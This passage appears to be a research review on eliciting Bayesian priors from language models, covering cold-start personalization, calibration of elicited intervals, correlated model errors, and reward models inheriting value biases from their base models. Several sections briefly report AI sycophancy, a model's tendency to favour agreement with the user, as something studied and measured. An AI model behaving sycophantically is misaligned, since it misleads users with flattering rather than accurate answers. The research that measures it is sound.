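*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026; first titled *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*) relies on such correlations. Its system, CAPE, learns a prior from other users' complete preferences about how an AI assistant should answer, including its tone and level of detail. CAPE then asks a new user five questions and uses each reply to update its estimates for up to 15 preferences. For example, after a user rejects a conversational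 tone, it asks about formal definitions.

CAPE averaged 80.8 and a system trained by reinforcement learning averaged 68.5, on a scale where 0 is an answer written without any information about the user and 100 is one written with her full profile. Giving everyone the population's average preferences, without asking any questions, scored about 75.5, so most of CAPE's performance also comes from what it has learned about people in general. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations, further questions barely improved on the population average. All the users were simulated. CAPE needed 50 complete profiles for each of its 80 training problems in every subject area, whereas Agentic-Priors needs none.

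### What the prior is worth in surveyed users

Hierarchical Bayes predicts better but needs data, so Arcanjo and colleagues asked how many people a company would have to survey to match the language model. They fitted hierarchical Bayes priors, with profiles, to random surveys of 2 to 400 people and found the survey size at which these priors began to predict better than Agentic-Priors at the cold start. They call this size the exchange rate.

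| | Surveyed users needed to match log-loss | 95% interval | Surveyed users needed to match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 10 | 6–23 | 6 |
| London trips | 18 | 13–21 | fewer than 6 |
| Cars, United States | 7 | 6–8 | fewer than 2 |
| Cars, China | 6 | 4–8 | 3 |
| Electric or petrol car | 18 | 13–33 | fewer than 3 |
| Beer | 38 | 23–65 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 12 | 9–14 | 4 |

Measured by log-loss, the prior is worth roughly 6 to 40 surveyed users. Measured by accuracy, it is worth at most about 6 on every dataset except beer, where the estimate is 65 but very uncertain (interval 19 to 432). Each surveyed user answers several questions, so the log-loss estimate of 10 users on Swissmetro corresponds to about 90 choices. Removing the profiles lowers the log-loss estimate from 10 to 6 users on Swissmetro and from 38 to 22 on beer, but makes little difference on the other datasets.

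The log-loss figures are higher partly because priors fitted to a handful of people can be badly overconfident, which log-loss penalizes heavily. This is why the prior for Chinese car buyers can match one fitted to about six people, even though it scored slightly worse than the uninformed prior. Fitting priors to small surveys more cautiously would probably lower these figures.

A company with a small survey could also combine the two sources, taking the prior's centre from the language model and its covariance from the survey. When Arcanjo and colleagues tested this, the combination had clearly lower log-loss than a prior built entirely from the survey only with 10 surveyed users for electric cars and with 10 or 15 for beer. With 25 or more, the survey's own centre was at least as good on every dataset.

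## How well calibrated language-model priors are

The 16-fold widening in *Agentic-Priors* suggests that a language model's stated ranges are far too narrow. But travellers' choices alone can't show exactly how wrong those ranges are, because nobody observes a traveller's true coefficients. Most research on calibration therefore uses quantities with known values, such as the average weight of a group of patients or the effect of a house's size on its price.

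### An audit with controls for memory

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) tested language models as a source of priors for linear regression, which predicts an outcome by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding the results. The language model reads a description of the dataset and the feature names, then gives a best guess and a standard deviation for each coefficient. Claude Opus 4.7 supplied most of the priors on the main benchmarks, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, supplied the rest.

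A model may do well only because it remembers the dataset, since tutorials have analysed the standard ones many times. Zou and Liu therefore replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1". Claude then gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient, every time, and Gemini's means were at or near zero on all 28 problems. The useful information came from the names, but a model could use them to recall the dataset as well as to reason about what the features mean.

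The 1,434 New York City house sales used to rule out memorisation were recorded between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could still have learned from older sales that large houses cost more.

Zou and Liu also gave the New York columns neutral names and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns, in 20 arrangements. In all 20, the model's guesses followed the descriptions rather than the columns. Predictions from a prior built on wrong descriptions were 10 per cent worse than those from a broad prior centred on zero. When the researchers kept the real names and shuffled only the descriptions, the prior hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems.

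The comparison priors all centre on zero, so they favour neither direction. One has a fixed standard deviation of 1, and others estimate from the data either a single spread for all coefficients or a separate one for each. The table compares the language model's prior with whichever of these did best on each dataset. It shows the root mean squared error (a measure of typical prediction error) after 20 training examples.

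| | Best zero-centred prior | Its error | Error with the language model's prior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales | One estimated spread | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California houses, simulated prices | Fixed standard deviation of 1 | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | One estimated spread | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California houses, real prices | Separate estimated spreads | 1.726 | 2.160 | +25% |

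The only clear gain was on the New York data, and it shrank to 2.2 per cent with 50 sales and disappeared with 100. The gain on simulated prices appeared only with 20 examples. The gain on diabetes could be due to chance, although it rose to 2.2 per cent when Zou and Liu combined both models' answers. On real California prices, a few extreme test cases caused the harm. Without them, the language model's prior had the lowest error, 0.686 against 0.705 for the best zero-centred prior.

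Zou and Liu then tested 18 more problems, having fixed the selection rules before they retrieved any of the datasets. They compared the language model's prior with the best zero-centred prior for each problem. The language model's prior was better on six problems, by 1.7 to 7.4 per cent, and worse on four, by 8.8 to 57 per cent. On the other eight, it ranged from 1.2 per cent better to 3.7 per cent worse. Two of the four failures, including the worst, were on artificial datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data had been generated.

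This comparison is demanding because an analyst would not know in advance which zero-centred prior would do best. The language model's prior had a lower error than the zero-centred prior with a fixed standard deviation of 1 on 14 of the 18 problems. *Agentic-Priors* uses this simpler kind of uninformed prior, which may be one reason the method's gains there were more consistent. It is also the fairer baseline at the cold start, since an agent that has seen no choices has no data from which to estimate a spread.

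### When a guess is better than none

A flat prior adds no information, so the estimate comes from the data alone. Zou and Liu use a classical result to show when an informative prior gives a more accurate estimate of a coefficient, on average, than a flat one. If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the condition is

$$n(\delta^2 - 2\tau^2) \le \sigma^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, $\delta$ is the distance between the prior's centre and the true coefficient, $\tau$ is the prior's standard deviation, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in one observation.

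Suppose the language model guesses 0.9 for a coefficient that is actually 0.3, so $\delta$ is 0.6, and $\sigma$ is 1. With $\tau = 0.3$, the bracket is $0.36 - 0.18 = 0.18$, and the condition holds for up to five observations. With six or more, the agent would do better without a prior. With $\tau = 0.45$, the bracket is negative, so the same wrong guess helps for any number of observations.

A flat prior is a weak baseline, however. A language model's guess improves on a zero-centred prior with the same spread only if the guess is closer than zero to the true value. A guess of 0.9 is an improvement if the true value is 0.5, but not if it is 0.3. The language model is therefore most likely to make the prior worse on attributes that the person hardly cares about.

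Zou and Liu generated three problems from formulas in physics and economics, without giving Gemini the formulas. Gemini got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and set every irrelevant one to exactly zero, but the sizes of its guesses were often wrong.

### Why asking again does not help

Averaging many answers removes only the errors that differ from one answer to the next. Zou and Liu found that the errors hardly differed across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and models from different companies, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer.

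Suppose a language model estimates what travellers would pay to save an hour. Its typical error is 8 francs, it correctly states a standard deviation of 8, and the errors in any two answers correlate at 0.95. The typical error of the average of 20 answers is

$$8\sqrt{0.95 + \frac{0.05}{20}} \approx 7.8 \text{ francs}$$

If the errors in the 20 answers were independent, the error in their average would have a standard deviation of $8/\sqrt{20} \approx 1.8$ francs. Logarithmic pooling, which here multiplies the 20 distributions together, assumes independence and so produces a standard deviation of 1.8 francs. The pooled 95 per cent interval extends only 3.5 francs either side of the estimate and contains the truth about 35 per cent of the time, whereas a single answer's interval would contain it 95 per cent of the time.

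Pooling also lowered coverage with real answers. On the diabetes data, Zou and Liu's 90 per cent intervals covered 76 per cent of the true coefficients when they used one answer from Gemini, and 10 per cent when they pooled 20. On the simulated California data, coverage fell from 42 per cent to zero.

AutoElicit avoids this false certainty because its mixture does not narrow as more answers are added. But the extra prompts seem to add little. When Zou and Liu imitated the method with 60 answers to 20 paraphrases, the centre of the prior was no closer to the truth on two of three datasets and only slightly closer on the third. In *Agentic-Priors*, averaging eight answers per traveller while keeping the spread fixed by the researchers gave a worse log-loss than using a single answer, however many observed choices the program used.

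Much of the shared error comes from confusing a regression coefficient with an overall association. A coefficient describes what a feature adds when the other features stay the same, whereas an overall association also reflects other features that vary with it. For example, houses with more bedrooms tend to cost more because they are larger, but among houses of equal size an extra bedroom may add nothing. After Zou and Liu removed the part of the error due to this confusion on the simulated California data, the correlations between different models' errors fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. Telling the model to hold the other features fixed, and giving it all their correlations, did not solve the problem. Other causes must also contribute, because on a test with randomly chosen coefficients the errors remained highly correlated after the same correction.

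Models also make correlated errors on tasks other than regression. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give an event a 70 per cent chance will have the same error whatever happens.

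More accurate models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, more accurate pairs are more likely to give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but voting could not identify which.

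### How often stated intervals contain the truth

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 400 questions about population statistics, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. They asked for an estimate and a 95 per cent interval. Depending on the model and its settings, the intervals contained the true value 9 to 44 per cent of the time.

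Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals covered 42.6 per cent of the true values, compared with 9.5 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on accuracy or coverage. In a small follow-up test, access to web search made the estimates worse overall.

Some of the estimates were also consistently too low. On questions about percentages from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18 per cent and the true median was 40.3 per cent. Wider intervals might have included more of the true values, but the estimates would still have been too low.

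In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked language models for a full prior distribution for each of 178 statistics on health, company finance and pay. They combined conditions at random to make memorised answers unlikely. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models' priors were about as informative as five real cases. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the prior's centre was closer to the truth than an estimate from five sampled cases for 74 per cent of health statistics, 51 per cent of finance statistics and 37 per cent of pay statistics.

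Even so, adding o4-mini's prior to five sampled cases gave a better estimate than the cases alone about 70 per cent of the time in each of the three fields.

A model's stated confidence was a poor guide to when its prior could be trusted. Greater confidence went with greater accuracy on the health statistics, but not reliably on finance or pay. The models were overconfident about health and finance and underconfident about pay. Renda and colleagues also varied the temperature, the instructions and the way they asked for the distribution, but none made an important difference.

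Zou and Liu also found uneven calibration. Claude's 95 per cent intervals covered all ten coefficients on the diabetes data but only four of ten on a breast cancer dataset, where Gemini's covered one. Widening every interval by the same factor would therefore make some priors too vague and leave others too narrow.

### Remedies for overconfidence

One remedy is to keep the language model's guesses but estimate the spread from the data. When the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the method Zou and Liu used sets the prior's variance to

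$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\lVert z - m \rVert^2}{p} - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

where $z$ contains the coefficients estimated from the data alone, $m$ contains the language model's guesses, and $p$ is the number of coefficients. The first term is the average squared gap between the two, and the second is the gap that noise alone would produce. With 20 observations and $\sigma^2 = 1$, noise accounts for 0.05. If the average squared gap is 0.30, the standard deviation becomes 0.5. If it is 0.04, the standard deviation becomes zero, and the program treats the guesses as certain.

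Estimating the spread greatly reduced the damage from bad guesses. On the test with random coefficients, the language model's guesses with its own spread raised log-loss by 0.095 compared with a zero-centred prior with a standard deviation of 1. Estimating the spread cut this increase to 0.023. On the worst of the 18 further problems, it reduced the harm from 57 to 1.9 per cent. Where the guesses were good, it did 0.5 to 2.5 per cent worse than using the model's own spread.

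Although this method made predictions safer, its uncertainty intervals were too narrow. With 20 examples, its 90 per cent intervals covered only 33 to 71 per cent of the true coefficients on the four main benchmarks, compared with 60 to 81 per cent for intervals based on the language model's own spread. One likely reason is that a small sample can agree with the guesses by chance, which makes the estimated spread too small. A preference learner that uses its uncertainty to decide whether to ask a question would then ask too few.

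A second remedy mixes the language model's prior with a broad one and uses Bayes' rule to shift weight between them as evidence arrives. If the two start with equal weight and the first observations are three times as probable under the broad prior, the language model's share falls to 25 per cent. On the random-coefficient test, the mixture cut the increase in log-loss to 0.010. On the external datasets, its error was at most 7.5 per cent above that of the best policy Zou and Liu compared, while a rule that either accepted or rejected the language model's prior outright was up to 13.9 per cent worse.

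The mixture also helps before an agent has any data. The agent can't yet estimate a spread, but the broad component makes its first predictions less confident.

Conformal recalibration instead uses cases with known answers to work out how much wider the intervals should be. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30 per cent of the questions and divided the error on each by the width of the stated interval. They then took a high percentile of these ratios, $q$, and made each new interval run from $q$ widths below the estimate to $q$ widths above it. Coverage came close to 95 per cent for most models and subjects.

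The value of $q$ was typically between 2 and 5. Because the formula applies $q$ on both sides, the new intervals are four to ten times as wide as the old ones, not two to five times as Hobor and colleagues describe. They recommend at least 15 known cases for each model and subject, but their formula needs 19 to guarantee 95 per cent coverage.

Recalibrating a prior over preferences requires known cases, which here are people whose preferences have already been measured. The prior in *Agentic-Priors* was usually only as useful as data from fewer than 20 such people, so a company that had surveyed enough people to recalibrate it could often get a better prior by fitting one to their choices.

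### What carries over to preferences

Two of Zou and Liu's benchmarks have yes-or-no outcomes and use logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula for choices between two options, so the mathematics applies fairly directly to preferences. One is the random-coefficient test, and the other uses the breast cancer data. On the breast cancer data, Claude's prior lowered log-loss from 0.279 to 0.247, while Gemini's raised it to 0.323.

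Hobor and colleagues and Renda and colleagues, however, asked about facts such as a population average, so an ideal interval reflects only uncertainty about that average. A prior for a new user must also allow for differences between people. Suppose a language model correctly estimates that the average traveller would pay 30 francs to save an hour, with a standard error of 4, and individuals vary with a standard deviation of 15. The right standard deviation for a new traveller is $\sqrt{4^2 + 15^2} \approx 15.5$. If the model answers with 4, it is well calibrated about the average but far too confident about the new traveller. This may partly explain why the ranges in *Agentic-Priors* were so narrow.

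Confusing overall associations with separate effects could also distort priors over preferences. Expensive hotel rooms tend to get better reviews, but most people would choose the cheaper of two otherwise identical rooms. *Agentic-Priors* fixes the direction of the price coefficient in advance and asks about options with identical time and cost, which should help, but the same kind of instruction did not solve the problem for Zou and Liu.

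*Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The paper used language models to simulate answers to three surveys in which Americans had chosen between vaccines, prospective immigrants or holiday destinations. The simulated answers were the starting estimates for a bandit, a program that recommends an option, observes whether the recommendation was right, and adjusts its estimates. Earlier work had found that starting a bandit this way reduced early mistakes by 14 to 20 per cent.

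Bayley and colleagues then reversed some of the simulated answers on purpose. Where the simulated preferences resembled people's real ones, the head start survived until about 30 per cent of the answers were reversed. It vanished at around 40 per cent, and above 50 per cent the simulated answers did harm. If people choose an option with probability $y$ and a share $f$ of the answers is reversed, the option's average in the simulated data becomes

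$$(1 - 2f)\,y + f$$

If people choose an option 80 per cent of the time, reversing 30 per cent of the answers at random lowers its share to 62 per cent, which is still a majority. Reversing half of them gives every option 50 per cent, so the answers no longer show which option people prefer.

The bandit could do worse than one that started with no data when the language model's preferences differed systematically from people's, even if no answers were reversed. The analysis measures this problem by the distance between the starting estimates and the truth, weighted by the amount of simulated data behind the estimates. Generating more simulated answers therefore makes a systematic error more harmful, much as pooling does.

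### The missing comparison with designer-listed sets

No published study appears to have compared the calibration of a language-model prior with that of a set of utility or reward functions listed by a designer. *Agentic-Priors* does not include such a set in its comparisons, and Gelpí and colleagues gave every method the same list. Zhang and colleagues replaced the hand-written hypotheses of earlier systems with generated ones, but they measured how many questions the system answered correctly, not how good its probabilities were.

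Other studies compare single reward functions by how well a robot performs with them. In *RF-Agent* (2026), rewards written by a small language model beat those of human experts on nearly all tasks. Two earlier systems, Eureka and Revolve, reached less than half of human performance on some tasks that involved handling small objects, such as stacking blocks. Neither the experts nor the language models attached probabilities to their rewards, so the results don't show how well calibrated the models are.

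*Residual Reward Models* (2025) tried using a single untuned reward written by a language model as a prior. For a walking task, the model chose the right quantities (speed, posture and height) but combined them in a way that rewarded the robot for not walking. Further learning had to cancel this part of the reward before it could improve on the rest. As in the regression studies, the language model was better at identifying what matters than how much it matters.

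The closest to a direct test is *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), which concerns digital programmes for changing health behaviour. It compares reward functions estimated from language models' and human raters' guesses about how people would respond. In one programme, Llama-3.3-70B's guesses gave a more accurate reward function than the raters', and across all the programmes the best models were about as good as the raters. Between 40 and 200 real observations per action were enough to give a more accurate reward function than either set of guesses did. The test is still indirect, because the raters guessed people's responses rather than writing a list of candidate reward functions with weights.

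One of Zou and Liu's experiments suggests how well a very simple hand-written prior would perform. A designer usually knows the direction of an effect, for example that travellers dislike high fares. Zou and Liu kept only the signs of the language model's guesses and set every size to 0.3. The table shows prediction errors after 20 examples, with a single spread estimated from the data in every case.

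| Centre of the prior | New York | California, simulated | Diabetes | California, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's guesses | 1.019 | 0.708 | 0.850 | 2.171 |
| Their signs only | 1.057 | 0.735 | 0.884 | 2.514 |
| Zero | 1.074 | 0.730 | 0.852 | 2.071 |

The signs alone did worse than the full guesses on all four datasets, and worse than zero on three, so the sizes help even though they are often inaccurate. But a competent designer would also know roughly which attributes matter most, and could correct signs that the language model got wrong. The uninformed prior in *Agentic-Priors* does not include even the signs, so the method's gains over that prior probably overstate its advantage over a carefully written one.

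## Values that reward models inherit from their base models

The systems described so far query a language model for its guesses, which the designers can inspect. A language model can also pass on a prior that developers didn't intend to use. To build a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, developers usually take an existing language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. They intend the scores to reflect those comparisons, but the reward model also retains some of what its base model learned from text.

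### Scoring every word as an answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a simple way to look for inherited values. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Across ten leading reward models, the choice of base model accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in rankings. One developer had trained two of the models on the same comparisons, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom". The scores reflect more than values, since the models also overvalued common words and were sensitive to how the question was phrased.

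In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the contrast was systematic. They used psychologists' word lists for agency, which means pursuing one's own goals (success, skills, freedom), and communion, which means forming and keeping relationships (love, family, friends). Ten reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

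When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as they should if the rankings reflect values. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43). If the results were normally distributed, a randomly chosen result from the family that ranked the words higher would be higher than one from the other family about 61 per cent of the time.

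The Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary, the Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words, averaging 3.67 and 2.33 respectively. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

Results for five other moral concerns were less clear. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on questions about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so Llama-based models, for example, ranked authority words higher as both the best and the worst thing. That looks more like a general tendency to rank those words highly as answers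 than a moral preference.

The ten models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, so this comparison alone can't separate the effects of model family and size.

A developer who chose a reward model by its benchmark score would probably not notice such differences. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* that scores on standard benchmarks were inconsistently related to how reward models handled bias, safety and moral questions. Many developers' reward models could also share the same inherited preference. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), more than half of the top 30 reward models on a leaderboard were built on a Llama 3 model.

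### The difference between two models as a reward

If the reward models inherited their preferences, the base models should have them too. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the listed nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and these preferences again reversed on the negative questions. This held for both the instruction-tuned versions and those that had only been pretrained.

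They then compared the two models across the whole vocabulary by treating the difference between them as a reward. The idea comes from the mathematics of tuning a chatbot. Developers usually train it to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from the model it started as. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best solution to this problem is

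$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of answering $y$ to prompt $x$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that answer, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

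The last term is the same for every answer, so it does not affect the ranking. The second formula works for any two language models that can produce the same answers, even if neither was tuned from the other. It gives the reward that would turn the first model into the second.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, with the invented probabilities below, and $\beta$ is 1.

| | Gemma | Llama | Log of the ratio | Weighted score |
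|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Love | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.98 | −0.54 |

The reward that turns Gemma into Llama is 2.23 higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". Gemma's odds of answering "Freedom" rather than "Love" are 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by $e^{2.23}$, or about 9.3, gives Llama's odds of 7 to 3.

With a real vocabulary, the plain log ratio gives high scores mostly to tokens that neither model is likely to produce. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama would score 13.8, far above "Freedom". Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, as in the last column, which lowers this token's score to about 0.000007. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When the prompts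 had the same format as in training, the ten highest-scoring tokens were exactly those words.

The measure ranked "Freedom" first out of 85,517 tokens when applied to the real Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the ten reward models.

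Single-token answers can still be misleading. Llama's other top-ranked tokens included "Friend", a communion word, and fragments such as "Un" and "Har", which could begin "Unity" and "Harmony". The contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" is robust, but it probably makes the two model families look more divided than their complete answers would. Christian and colleagues list short answers as a limitation, along with the difficulty of comparing models that split words into tokens differently. They note that the 2025 paper's searches for longer answers, up to nine tokens, gave similar results.

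### How much preference data it takes

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They trained one pair on 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then levelled off without closing. The Gemma-based model had moved towards agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model towards communion words such as "families".

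They repeated the training with different amounts of data from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The amount of data affected the results, but its source made little difference.

| Base models | Comparisons | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Smaller with more data, but still open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Roughly offset |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Still open |
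| Llama and Gemma, different training method | More than 630,000 | Still large |

Qwen2.5-3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and training on the Skywork data did not narrow its gap. The models in the last row came from other researchers, who used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. This method may also preserve the base model's values, so the row doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few under ordinary training.

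The figure of roughly 100,000 comparisons therefore applies to one pair of small models and one contrast between two values. Christian and colleagues add that offsetting several inherited preferences at once may take more comparisons. They also trained only a small set of added weights, and training all the weights might have moved the reward models further from their starting points.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar persistence in chatbots. In the test, a speaker has tasted a friend's cake, thinks it deserves one star, and must choose what to say from phrases such as "not amazing". A statistical model of human politeness then estimates from the choices how much weight goes to being informative, being kind and how the speaker comes across.

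Murthy and colleagues tuned a Qwen and a Llama model in eight combinations of model, preference dataset and algorithm, using two datasets and two algorithms, PPO and DPO. PPO trains the chatbot to earn a high score from a reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons in the dataset. The weights the models put on values such as being informative changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset shifted these weights, but Qwen continued to put more weight on being informative than Llama did.

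The one exception was that under PPO, all four chatbots ended with about the same value, 0.7, for how informative rather than kind the speaker wants to appear. They shared a reward model, ArmoRM, which is one of the six Llama-based models in the 2026 study. This may have made their values converge, though Murthy and colleagues did not test it.

Removing a bias directly from the reward model may be an alternative to using more data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to long answers and removed it, which reduced the model's length bias without making it less accurate. The same approach did not work well for sycophancy, the tendency to favour agreement with the user. They did not try it on agency and communion, which may be as hard to isolate as sycophancy.

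### How far the comparison with a prior holds

A gap that shrinks with more data looks like evidence outweighing a prior, but this can happen only if the data are relevant to the question. If two Bayesian learners start out 80 and 20 per cent sure that people value agency over communion, observations unrelated to either value won't change those probabilities, however many the learners see.

Most preference data may be uninformative in this way. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that the preferred and rejected answers in two popular datasets usually expressed similar values and differed mainly in style. They then generated pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. Using DPO to reward the supportive answers raised a Llama model's average support for immigration by 53 percentage points, while DPO on UltraFeedback, one of the popular datasets, raised it by 2 points.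 A few thousand comparisons that directly concern a value may therefore shift a model's stance more than 100,000 ordinary ones.

The same experiment shows a limit of the analogy with Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule gives one posterior for a given prior and set of evidence, but the same data shifted the model's support for immigration a lot under DPO and almost not at all under PPO. How much the data changes the model depends on the choice of algorithm and its settings.

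Reward-model training is even further from Bayes' rule. The base model provides the initial weights, and nothing in the standard training objective represents a prior over what people want. The trained model depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. Christian and colleagues also trained on their data twice, which for a Bayesian learner would mean counting each comparison twice.

Tuning the chatbot more closely resembles Bayesian updating, since the formula for $\pi^{*}$ multiplies a starting distribution, $\pi_0$, by a reward term, as Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood. However, $\pi_0$ is a distribution over answers, not over hypotheses about people's preferences. The reward term isn't a real likelihood either, because developers choose $\beta$, which sets how strong the evidence is. Fan (2026) adds in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*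 that practical algorithms may not reach the formula's solution.

The base model can also influence the result twice, through the starting policy $\pi_0$ and through the reward model. Suppose a chatbot starts with a 70 per cent chance of answering "Freedom" and a 30 per cent chance of answering "Love". A neutral reward model leaves these chances unchanged. A reward model built on the same base might score "Freedom" 0.5 higher than "Love", and with $\beta = 0.5$ that raises the chance of "Freedom" to 86 per cent, although no person has expressed a preference for it. Reducing the influence of $\pi_0$ would remove only part of this effect.

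### Pretraining or later tuning

Researchers elicit priors from language models such as GPT-4 and Qwen3-32B, which have been through several rounds of tuning after pretraining, so a bias in their answers could come from any stage. Christian and colleagues found the difference between Llama and Gemma in the pretrained versions, which is good evidence that it begins there. But they trained all their own reward models from instruction-tuned versions, as Murthy and colleagues did with their chatbots, so neither set of experiments shows how much that earlier tuning contributed.

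Other studies attribute more of a model's values to later training. Bhatia and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, to pretrained models. Fine-tuning on one set of examples raised a Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Another set raised neutral answers by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15. Preference training on the popular datasets usually changed answers less, although one algorithm raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

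Google DeepMind researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved very similarly to the released ones on most safety tests, so reinforcement learning had added little. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, and the researchers limit their conclusion to Gemini.

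Later training seems to shape sycophancy more than pretraining does. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 29 models through training and compared which questions made each one give in to a user's opinion. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern as the finished model, the pretrained versions had a median of 0.03. The models could give in more or less often as later training went on, but the pattern formed almost entirely after pretraining. An inherited preference for agency words is therefore little evidence of where a model's other biases come from.

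*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for elicited priors. In that study, models estimated what percentage of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. With errors in opposite directions cancelling out, the pretrained version of Gemma 3 12B was off by an average of 0.9 percentage points and the tuned version by 9.8. Tuning also cut the variance of the answers by a factor of 33. A single answer from the tuned model was still more accurate, but its answers clustered around a value that was consistently off. This resembles the problem in *Agentic-Priors*, where a prior based on the spread of repeated answers was too narrow.

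Amin and colleagues suggest that safety training may make toxicity estimates more cautious, though their comparison can't establish the cause. Pretrained models would be hard to use instead, because the largest one they tried, Gemma 3 27B, gave a usable answer for only 19 of 120 comments.

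## Whose preferences the prior describes

A prior may fit one group of people well and another badly. *Agentic-Priors* allows a small test of this, because two of its datasets come from the same 2012–2013 survey, in which car buyers in the United States and in three Chinese cities chose among petrol, hybrid and electric cars. Qwen3-32B supplied the priors for both countries, and the prompts differed mainly in the country, currency and units. Assigning equal probability to each of the three cars offered would give a log-loss of 1.099 (lower is better).

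| | US accuracy | US log-loss | China accuracy | China log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed prior | 33.6% | 1.101 | 36.3% | 1.100 |
| Language-model prior, with profile | 52.3% | 0.989 | 43.6% | 1.150 |
| Language-model prior, no profile | 56.5% | 0.962 | 44.6% | 1.077 |
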